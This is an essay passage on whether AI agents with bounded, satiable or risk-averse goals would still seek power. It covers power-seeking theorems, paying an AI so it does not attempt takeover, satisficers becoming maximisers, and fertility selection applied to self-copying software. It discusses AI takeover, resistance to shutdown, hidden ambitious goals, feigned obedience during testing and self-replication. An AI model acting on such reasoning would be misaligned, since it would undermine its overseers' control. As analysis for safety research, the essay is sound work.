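| Bounded: 1 − e^(−r) | 0.993 | Almost 1 | None |

The bounded agent takes more risk when it has less. With 3 units its utility is 0.950, and it would accept the 1% risk to reach 3.3. Once it has about 4.6 units, it refuses every expansion that carries this risk. Anyone who watched it only in its early years could easily mistake it for an agent that would never stop expanding.

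Suppose the agent with 5 units already faces a 2% risk of losing everything, perhaps to a rival, and could cut the risk to 1%. Doing so would raise its expected utility by 0.01 × 0.993, or about 0.0099, which is more than it could gain from all the growth still open to it. It would give up as much as 0.91 of its 5 units for this protection, while an agent with linear utility would give up only 0.05. A satiated agent therefore still has a motive to seek security, even though it no longer has one to take risks for growth.

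### Whether security requires expansion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that even a goal with a clear end can lead an agent to use enormous resources. One of his examples is an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to keep checking. Another inspection might raise its confidence only from 99.9% to 99.99%, but the AI has no better use for its resources.

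*Can the AI be satisfied*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. The AI could always use more energy to make sure the car was red, and more matter to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. It might even prepare for aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

One reply is that expansion is itself dangerous. Suppose an agent faces a 2% risk of total loss and can halve the risk by doubling its defences, but each doubling carries a 0.1% risk of provoking a war that destroys it. The first four doublings cut the risk of loss by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points. A fifth would cut it by only 0.0625 points, less than the 0.1 points of war risk it would add, so the agent stops at sixteen times its original defences. If each doubling carried only a 0.001% risk of war, the agent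 would stop after ten, with about a thousand times its original defences. It stops in both cases, but an agent limited only by caution can still grow a great deal if growth is fairly safe.

The process can also stop if continuing has drawbacks that the agent cares about. The paperclip AI has no other use for its steel and electricity, so it loses nothing it values by using them. But its designers could make it dislike effort, so that each inspection lowers its utility by 0.0001. It would then make the inspection that raises its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009, but not the one that raises it to 99.999%, a gain of only 0.00009. This works only if the AI also dislikes effort by machines that it builds. Otherwise, it could avoid the penalty by building a machine to do the inspections.

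Discounting the future weakens the argument about distant aliens. If an agent gives each year 0.01% less weight than the year before, an attack a million years from now has about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of an attack today. But the same agent would give almost full weight to a possible attack by a rival next year.

All three replies are strongest when expansion means taking territory from someone else. Launching Bostrom's self-copying probes into empty space would take few resources and provoke nobody. But the probes might change their goals and return as rivals, so an agent that cared mainly about safety might prefer not to send them. So whether security requires expansion depends on whether neighbours, including any the agent creates, are more dangerous than empty space.

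### Agents that settle for good enough

An agent with bounded utility still prefers a utility of 0.9934 to one of 0.9933. A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option that is good enough. If its threshold is 0.99, it has no reason to use resources to get from 0.9933 to 0.9934.

Satisficers may not remain satisficers, according to Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong imagines a satisficer that is content with an expected nine paperclips, for example because it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser with the same goal would do at least as well, because it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser may be easier than finding a plan of its own.

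A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its goal. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is not enough. As a maximiser she would choose ten, and her expected total would be nine, so she turns herself into a maximiser before the show begins.

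The example depends on Sally falling short of her threshold. If she had wanted only 8.5 paperclips, she could have stayed as she was. Other readers pointed out that she could also remain a satisficer and choose a complete strategy in advance, including a promise to turn down the nine paperclips. So Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer might become a maximiser, but not that it usually has a reason to.

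A harder problem is that "good enough" does not determine what a satisficer will do. It would find a one in a million chance of nine million paperclips as acceptable as nine paperclips for certain, because both have an expected value of nine. One reader thought that a satisficer might make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. That is likely if the agent chooses the safest acceptable plan, but less likely if it takes the first one it finds. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the work, and the maximiser would continue after the satisficer had met its goal.

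### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published mathematical results about goals in general, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Leaving aside some technical details, they define the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

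Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and γ is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the step before. The average covers all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has power if it is in a good position to achieve many different goals.

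As in Tarsney's example of the two doors, the choice that leaves more options is usually better. Suppose a machine can shut down permanently or enter a room with two places, and can stay in either place forever. If the three possible endings have different rewards, shutdown is best in a third of the ways to assign them. With nine places in the room, it would be best in only a tenth. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of those open to it in another, with only the names of the states changed. Then at least as many assignments of rewards give the agent more power in the first state as give it more power in the second.

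The result is weaker for agents that are easily pleased. Suppose the machine likes two of the three endings equally, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Shutdown is worse than staying on only when its reward is 0, which happens in a third of the assignments, and is equally good in the rest. The theorem still holds because shutdown is never better, but most of these machines would have no reason to resist it.

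*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related distinction between having extra options and acquiring resources. Extra options cannot lower the best result an agent can expect if it gives up nothing to get them and its existing options stay unchanged. But acquiring resources in the real world can take time, change the environment or provoke a response. An agent with bounded utility has little to gain from the extra options, so even a small drawback can outweigh that gain.

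The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires, and reached more modest conclusions. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Gallow found that such agents are only somewhat more likely to make choices that keep their desires unchanged or leave them more choices later. Gallow found no similar tendency towards survival, and would give no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own. Clark answers that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely, whatever other goals it might have had. This is correct for such goals, but an agent that has already finished its task may lose nothing by being shut down.

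Gallow also doubts that taking power from humans would preserve an agent's options. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that it might remove some, for example by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. An AI that needed trading partners would lose options by eliminating them.

Thorstad's own objections are to the step from the theorem to a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and then conjecture that these agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. But by "power" they mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek.

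Thorstad also changes the example by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once it enters, the agent can't leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there, so designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same. Thorstad agrees, but then the number of states an option leads to no longer predicts what the agent will do.

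Thorstad's last objection is that the agent could never have had most of the rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these outcomes would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes would create many more rearrangements in which he commits a crime. Yet he is no more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training does not assign an AI's goals at random either. It can go wrong, but it might also produce satiable goals.

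### Training AI systems to be content with little

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to have bounded utility on purpose. They use the same kind of function as in the worked example, with wealth w measured in dollars:

U(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose an AI has goals its developers did not intend and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is linear, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. With the function above, attempting takeover is worth at most 0.50 to it. A 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), slightly more than 0.50, so it takes the payment. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI whose utility levelled off 10,000 times more slowly would need about $3.94 million, or roughly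 $1,000 a day, which the developers might still be able to afford if its work were valuable enough.

The method fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid, as an extremely powerful AI might be. Forethought therefore proposes the method mainly for earlier systems, which could help make later ones safe.

Forethought also considers whether such an AI would attempt a takeover for security. In its example, the AI wants blue paperclips and dreads red ones, and there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips appear. A successful takeover would prevent this, so attempting one halves the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but in about half of those cases it will have received its $394 and made 394 blue paperclips. With this utility function, the blue paperclips make up for about 98% of the harm. The chance of a catastrophe without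 the blue paperclips is 9.8%, slightly below the 10% risk if it attempts a takeover, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

This answers the worry only if a payment would still help in a catastrophe. If the AI fears its own destruction, or a war in which the loser keeps nothing, $394 may be useless if that happens. The agent with 5 units faced this problem, since losing everything left it nothing to spend, and it was willing to give up a lot for protection.

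Some evidence suggests that developers can train this kind of caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to behave as if they always had a description of a risk-averse character in front of them. The models were meant to take a certain $39 over a 50% chance of $100, but to gamble if the certain sum was only $37. When the researchers presented the choices in new ways, such as hiding one inside a longer task, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for versions trained directly on the original format.

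The results were less encouraging for the two Gemma models, for which direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested how precisely it had learned the target. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The models were choosing between imaginary sums of money, and nobody can safely test whether they would stay cautious if they had a real chance to take over the world.

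Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes finding out what an AI already wants and providing it if doing so takes few resources. For example, an AI might want a high score on each task, and its developers could give it one whenever they did not catch it misbehaving. Redwood Research compares this desire to hunger, because most hungry people would steal if they had no other way to eat but rarely need to once they are well fed.

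It is hard to know what the AI wants. When Alex Mallen, who wrote the proposal, offered Claude Opus 4.6 various rewards, it generally denied having such preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose. An AI might also hide an ambitious goal and ask only for something modest.

### Wants with and without a ceiling

People seem to have both kinds of want. In Gallup's 2023 survey, Americans' average ideal family size was 2.7 children. The figure has stayed between about 2.5 and 2.7 since the late 1970s, while income per person has roughly doubled. Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan analysed 168 European surveys from 1979 to 2012 and found that two children had become the most common ideal almost everywhere in Europe. In rich countries, the desire for children therefore seems to be satisfied at two or three.

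That limit can change, however. Women in Niger gave an ideal of about nine children in a 2012 national survey, and the average ideal among Americans was about 3.6 in the 1950s. Surveys like Gallup's also ask what is ideal for a family in general, so people may be describing a custom or allowing for the cost of children, not reporting how many they would want if children were free.

Money is different. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers worked together to resolve the disagreement in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They reanalysed reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones had prompted them at random moments to record how they felt.

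For most people, happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so an increase from $100,000 to $200,000 was associated with about the same gain in happiness as an increase from $50,000 to $100,000. Happiness stopped rising at about $100,000 for roughly the least happy fifth of people, but rose faster above that point for the happiest 30%.

This looks like diminishing marginal utility without a ceiling, at least over the incomes in the study. But the effect was small, with median happiness differing by only about five points out of a hundred between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The scale also stops at a hundred, so it could not show happiness rising without limit. And a limit on happiness would not prove that ambition is limited, because people may keep pursuing money that makes them little happier.

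*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an agent with both satiable and insatiable wants is insatiable overall. A diver with enough oxygen stops thinking about oxygen but may still want to improve the world. Even if a single power station could satisfy all but one of an AI's goals, the AI would still want more energy if the remaining goal could always use more.

The mathematics supports this if expansion is safe. Suppose an agent's utility is mostly bounded, with a small unbounded part:

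U(r) = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−r)) + 0.1 × log(1 + r)

When the agent has nothing, 90% of the value of a small gain in resources comes from the bounded part. The unbounded part supplies 73% of that value at 5 units and more than 99% at 10 units. Beyond that, the agent responds to free resources almost exactly as if the bounded part did not exist.

Risk makes a large difference, because a failed expansion would also take away everything that satisfies the bounded part. For an agent that already has 5 units, the table shows how many units a successful expansion must leave it with before it will accept a given risk of losing everything.

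| Risk of losing everything | Insatiable want only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.11 units | 5.52 units |
| 10% | 6.3 units | 17.6 units |
| 50% | 35 units | About 258,000 units |

An agent with only the insatiable want would accept a 50% chance of ruin for a 50% chance of becoming seven times as rich. The mixed agent would refuse the same odds unless success made it more than 50,000 times as rich. The mixed agent therefore behaves like its insatiable part when expansion is safe, but much more like its satiable part when expansion is dangerous. This may be one reason that people who never stop wanting money seldom risk their homes to get it. Forethought suggests that risk aversion also helps to explain why humans rarely try to take over the world.

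Redwood Research describes a similar effect in an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once its developers have satisfied the easy motives, only the ambition guides what it does next. But it still cares about losing what it has, so the risk of being caught deters it much more than it would deter a purely ambitious AI. This deterrent weakens as the AI becomes powerful enough to succeed without much risk.

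An agent with an insatiable want may also value something that expansion would damage. In the mixture above, a tenfold increase in already large resources adds only about 0.23. If the agent counted the harm to other people as a loss of 0.5, it would turn down the increase even if success were certain. It would still settle an empty planet, where it would harm nobody.

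## Whether inheritance is faithful enough for selection to restore growth

Even if most people are content with one or two children, the few who want five or six could eventually make up most of the population if enough of their children also have large families. If most of those children have small families instead, large families will keep adding people to the rest of society without ever outnumbering it. The outcome depends mainly on the fidelity of transmission, the probability that an offspring or copy keeps its parent's reproductive behaviour. In one model of human fertility, inheritance brings births back up within decades, but in another the population can shrink for ever even though daughters tend to resemble their mothers in family size.

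### A model in which births recover

The UN assumes that once a country has completed the demographic transition, its fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

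Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in. Heritability, h², is the share of variation between people that comes from genetic differences.

θ is larger than f because big families contain more of the children. Suppose three women have no children, two children and four children, an average of two. Of the six children, two grow up in a family of two and four in a family of four, so the average child's family has 3.3 children. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation will have 2 + 0.3 × 1.3, or about 2.4 children per woman.

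Collins and Page chose a heritability of 0.3 because twin and family studies in low-fertility countries usually find values between 0.2 and 0.4. Heritability seems to have been close to zero before the demographic transition, and among Danish twins it rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. This may be because a woman with little desire for children would probably have had several anyway in 1800, whereas her descendants can choose to have none.

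The model also assumes that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a constant average rate. For this distribution, θ is always one more than f, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman in every 30-year generation, whatever its starting level. A region that began at 1.6 in the early 2010s would reach 2.45 by the end of the century, almost exactly the level Collins and Page project for Europe.

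| Projection for the end of the century | UN's assumption | With heritability of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| World total fertility rate | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European total fertility rate | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American total fertility rate | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Fertility has since fallen faster than the model projected. World fertility had dropped to 2.19 births per woman by 2024, already below the model's figure for 2100. US fertility has dropped below 1.6, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Demographic Dead End* (2026). UN DESA now expects a world population of 10.2 billion in 2100, about a billion fewer than the model projected even without heritability.

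Fertility could still be heritable despite these figures. At the model's rate, selection would add only 0.1 children per woman in ten years, and a larger fall from other causes would hide that increase. But American fertility has fallen by about 0.4 children per woman since 2007, more than selection would add in a generation. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new lifestyles or other shocks will reduce births, and that such changes could delay a recovery.

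### A model in which a fertile group shrinks

In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) divide women into high-fertility and low-fertility types. They count only daughters, so replacement is one daughter per woman. A daughter usually, but not always, has the same type as her mother.

In the simplest case, daughters of low-fertility women never become high-fertility women. If each high-fertility woman has F daughters and each of those keeps her mother's type with probability p, the next generation contains p × F high-fertility women for every one in this generation. The group shrinks if:

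p × F < 1

A high-fertility group whose women average 1.2 daughters each must keep at least 83% of those daughters to avoid shrinking. If it keeps 80%, every 100 women have 120 daughters, but only 96 stay in the group.

Arenberg and colleagues also work through a case in which daughters of either type of mother can switch to the other type. High-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, 75% of whom are also low-fertility. Whatever mixture the population starts with, it settles at about three-quarters high-fertility women. The table follows 1,000 women in that mixture to the next generation.

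| | Women now | Their daughters | Daughters of high type | Daughters of low type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-fertility | 755 | 906 | 725 | 181 |
| Low-fertility | 245 | 81 | 20 | 61 |
| Total | 1,000 | 987 | 745 | 242 |

The population shrinks by 1.3% in each generation, although most women belong to a type that more than replaces itself. Yet fertility runs strongly in families. Daughters of high-fertility women have 1.03 daughters each on average, compared with 0.55 for daughters of low-fertility women. Arenberg and colleagues think other writers have mistakenly treated such correlations as proof that growth will return.

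The example is close to the dividing line between decline and growth. If high-fertility families kept 82% of their daughters instead of 80%, the population would grow by 0.7% a generation. The model therefore gives no reason to expect permanent decline in general. Whether growth returns depends on the values of p and F, and a correlation between mothers and daughters is not enough to determine them.

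### Genes and customs

The two models differ greatly in the fertility they assign to children who do not take after their parents. In Collins and Page's equation, such a child's fertility moves towards the population average, which keeps rising, so lower heritability slows the recovery without preventing it. Even with a heritability of 0.01, fertility would rise by 0.01 every generation indefinitely. In Arenberg and colleagues' model, a daughter who switches to low fertility has as few children as any other low-fertility woman, and that number never rises.

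A woman who leaves a strict religious community may have two children instead of the six she would have had by staying. The second model describes her well in this respect, because she has given up a custom. But she still has her parents' genes, and if they make her slightly keener on children than her new neighbours are, the first model better describes that part of her inheritance. Arenberg and colleagues accept that fixed probabilities of switching type do not fit standard genetics. In other versions of their model, the chance of switching depends on how common each type is, and the population can still end up declining.

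A gene that raises fertility may spread and still have too small an effect to restore growth. Suppose a gene adds 0.3 children to a cultural average of 1.2. Its carriers have more children than everyone else, so it spreads until the whole population averages 1.5 children per woman, but the population still shrinks. For selection to restore growth, further genes would have to raise fertility more, and the cultural average would have to stop falling in the meantime.

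The biologist Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, worries that genetic change could even make recovery harder. When couples want only one or two children, those who conceive easily gain little advantage, and fertility treatment lets some infertile couples pass on the genes responsible. Over many generations, this could reduce people's physical ability to conceive. This process is slower and more speculative than a change in how many children people want, and fertility treatment also helps people have the children they want.

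### A supply of new reasons to have small families

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled the competition between inheritance and cultural change. In their first model, children inherit a preference for a large or small family from their parents, but can act on it only if at least one of their role models has a family of that size. At the start everyone has a large family, but 80% of people would choose a small one if any of their role models had one.

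Once a few people adopt the new lifestyle, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. The people who still have large families are now mostly those who prefer them, and they pass that preference on to more children than anyone else. Fertility then recovers within the model's 25 generations.

In the second model, some people's preferences differ from their parents', and new lifestyles keep appearing. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) explains that fertility still rises after the first fall, but not to its old level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

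Collins and Page reply that new lifestyles may have less and less effect on fertility. Women in rich countries already have reliable contraception and careers, and very few children die, so people who still have large families do so despite these conditions. Another change of the same kind would hardly affect them. Lowering fertility again would require something they have not yet faced, such as virtual reality attractive enough to replace much of human company.

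That reply would be more convincing if people who resisted one change usually resisted the next. A religious couple who ignored the contraceptive pill might be as likely as anyone else to have fewer children because housing is expensive or because they spend their evenings on their phones. Arenberg and colleagues report that religious American women have consistently had more children than non-religious ones, but that completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. So both F and p seem to have been falling in this case.

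Ideas about family size can also spread between people who are not related, whereas genes pass only from parents to children. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, far more people than a mother who influences mainly her own six children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which a preference for contraception spreads even though natural selection strongly favours larger families, provided people learn enough from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, find that low death rates help such ideas spread despite selection, because generations turn over more slowly and people have more time to imitate one another.

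### Whether fertility has ever recovered

If selection were already strong, fertility should have begun to recover in the countries where it fell first. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked for such recoveries using completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year had over their lifetimes. Postponed births do not distort this measure.

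*Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), an economist's summary of a paper, reports 24 countries where completed fertility had ever fallen below 1.9. No later group of women in any of those countries reached 2.1. The baby boom after the Second World War is the only large rise in completed fertility on record. Even Romania's abortion ban did not change how many children women eventually had.

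At Collins and Page's rate, a country's fertility would rise from 1.8 to 2.1 children per woman in only 30 years if nothing else changed. German fertility has been below replacement since the early 1970s, so the lack of recovery counts against selection that fast, unless cultural change has been cancelling it out. It is much weaker evidence against selection that would take ten generations.

Selection works faster when some people have many children and others have none. Suppose half of all women have three children and half have none. The average is 1.5, but every child grows up in a family of three, and with heritability of 0.3 the breeder's equation gives a rise of 0.45 in the next generation. If half the women have two children and half have one, the average is the same but the rise is only 0.05. In Geruso and Spears' figures for the countries with good records, childlessness accounts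 for 37% of the fall in completed fertility between women born in 1956 and women born in 1976. Most of the fall came from mothers having smaller families, which leaves less variation for selection to act on than a growing divide between parents and the childless would.

Direct comparisons of parents and children also show that people from large families tend to have more children. In Denmark, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8% of those born in 1968 and 1969, but they had 15.1% of the babies born by the end of 1994 to everyone born in those years. They were only about 26 by then, so part of the difference may be that people from large families start having children earlier. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* confirms the link in France, but finds that it was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as in the generation born in the late 1920s. Most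 earlier studies of other rich countries found that the link was stable or growing.

Limits on fertility can last a long time if couples who exceed them do not pass that behavior on to their children. For more than 500 years, many people in western Europe married late or not at all, so they had far fewer children than they could have. Clark and Cummins argue that this custom survived because people learned it from society and hardly at all from their parents. Some couples married early and had more children, but those children married as late as everyone else.

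In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson similarly finds it suspicious that selection is supposed to start working now, when it did not rescue the declining Greek and Roman empires or prevent the fall in fertility over the past few centuries. A co-author of the 2019 paper replied that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture can keep overcoming an effect that accumulates in every generation. The Danish twin data suggest an answer to Hanson's point about the ancient empires, since selection has little effect when heritability is close to zero. But low heritability cannot explain the past century, when heritability was higher and fertility fell anyway.

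A late recovery would also leave a much smaller population than an early one. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that the population will level off at about eight billion if world fertility begins to return to replacement in 2125, but at between two and four billion if the return begins in 2175. They cite an estimate of a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250 and in 2300.

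### Fertile and insular groups

Averages for whole countries could hide a small group that easily meets Arenberg and colleagues' condition. A group that nobody joins grows if the share of its daughters who stay and keep its customs exceeds 2.1 divided by its total fertility rate. The table applies this test to the Amish and to Jewish women in Israel, where the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox, have the largest families.

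| Group | Children per woman | Share of daughters who must stay |
|---|---|---|
| Amish | 6.0 | 35% |
| Haredi women today | 6.1 to 6.5 | 32–34% |
| Haredi women, forecast for the late 2030s | 4.3 | 49% |
| Other religious Jewish women, same forecast | 2.3 | 91% |
| Secular and less religious Jewish women, same forecast | 1.7 | Impossible |

The Amish figure comes from *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025), which compared a national survey with population directories that the Amish compile themselves. Both sources gave just over six children per woman, about the same as for Amish women born in the 1950s. Very few outsiders convert, so the growth comes from births. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* notes that the Amish have multiplied even though a substantial share of them leave.

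Haredi fertility is less stable. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports a rate of 6.1 children per woman, the lowest in 43 years, while Israel National News reports 6.5, citing the Israel Democracy Institute. The forecasts in the table come from the Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) and are based on how many children women now in their twenties are having. Even at 4.3, the Haredim would grow quickly if most of their daughters stayed. But a fall of about two children per woman in fifteen years would be a reason not to assume that F stays constant.

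Hanson argues in *The Insular Fertile Future* that the groups most likely to end the decline are highly fertile and insular. High fertility alone is not enough, because many young people leave highly fertile groups for the surrounding culture. A group that kept its members away from that culture's schools, media and values would lose fewer of them. Hanson's default forecast in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* is that the economy starts to decline in about forty years and keeps declining for several centuries, until insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews restore growth.

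The arithmetic makes it plausible that a high-fertility group could restore growth. The Amish have doubled roughly every 20 years since 1900, and at that pace 400,000 people would become ten billion in about 290 years, or only about ten generations. But they would have to keep their children in the community and preserve their customs throughout, while their circumstances changed completely. Today the Amish sell their products to a much larger society and use its hospitals. If they made up half the population, they would have to train their own surgeons, although they reject education beyond school. There would not be enough farmland for everyone either, and Stone and colleagues already see modest signs of birth control in the less strict Amish communities, but none among women who live on farms without telephones.

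The customs that keep Amish families large also limit other kinds of expansion. Ten billion Amish would be a case of lineage expansion on Earth, but people who avoid much of modern technology are unlikely to build starships. Descendants who took up advanced technology would have to give up part of the way of life that kept their families large. Hanson's argument about frontier colonists requires a lineage that is both fertile and technically ambitious, and no human group has yet shown that it can remain both for many generations.

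### Copies of software

Arenberg and colleagues wrote about people, but we can apply their condition to software that copies itself. Let F be the average number of lasting copies that each program leaves, and p the probability that a copy inherits its maker's copying behavior. The calculation below uses invented figures. It starts with 1,000 programs, each leaving 1.2 copies, and assumes that a copy that loses this behavior never regains it.

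| Fidelity (p) | p × F | Programs still copying after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 17 |
| 0.84 | 1.01 | About 2,200 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | About 2.2 million |
| 0.999 | 1.20 | About 75 billion |

A hundred human generations take about 3,000 years. Programs that copied themselves once a day could reach that number in a little over three months, with enough hardware. F depends on whether another copy is worth making, but for a given F, software could meet the condition far more easily than a religious community can.

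Computers copy files almost perfectly, but a copy may behave differently after it has run for a while, learned from its work or gone through further training. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance each week of losing the habit. If it makes its own copies after ten weeks, fidelity (F) is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the line grows. If it waits twenty weeks, F is about 0.82 and p × F falls to 0.98, so the line dies out. An agent that needs years of experience before it can build a successor, such as one settling a distant planet, might therefore pass on the habit less faithfully than a simple program that copies itself at once.

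Accurate copying also preserves restraint. Assadi suggests, for example, that AI systems could keep a civilisation's values unchanged. If a company runs a million copies of a program that never copies itself without permission, the next generation will be just as restrained, and selection will have no differences to act on.

Copying errors can create the missing differences. If one copy in a thousand turned into a program that copied itself whenever it could, the company would have a thousand of them in every generation. If the rate were one in ten billion, the first would take about 10,000 generations to appear. If the number of copies each one made varied randomly around 1.2, roughly two-thirds of their lines would die out by chance while they were still small. More accurate copying makes expansionist programs rarer but makes their lines more likely to last. Expansion is most likely when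 copying is accurate enough to keep p × F above one but still occasionally produces an expansionist program.

People can also introduce differences. Rival companies train different systems, and users modify models they can download. One developer might keep all its own copies restrained, but it could not ensure that everyone else did the same.

### Whether selection favours AI systems that spread

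Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI systems whether or not anyone intends it to. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do well.

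Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to reward AI systems that take over human work, gain influence and are hard to switch off. For example, a company that has a person check each decision may lose customers to a competitor that does not, and other firms will then copy the competitor's system. Over many rounds of competition, the most common systems would be those best at spreading, even if nobody wanted that. Hendrycks thinks people could resist this by giving AI systems safer goals, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

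The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* (2024) that selection by people resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Wolves that were good at looking after themselves left the most descendants, but dog breeders chose animals that were gentle and obedient. AI developers can also choose deliberately and look ahead, so even fierce competition between them need not favour selfish systems. If customers prefer assistants that stop when told to, the market will reward developers who make them.

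That is a strong objection to the idea that selection always produces a drive to expand. But it holds only if people can recognise the traits they are choosing, and a system that only appears obedient during testing would sell just as well as one that is obedient. Domestication can also make a lineage enormous without making its members want to multiply. There are more than 20 billion chickens because people want eggs and meat, and a well-behaved program could spread to a billion computers because people find it useful.

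Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves, ordinary natural selection would apply to them and they could become very dangerous. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that AI models were increasingly able to copy themselves to other computers under test conditions. For a population to grow outside a test, each copy would also have to find computing power, keep access to it and avoid removal long enough to leave more than one successor that did the same.
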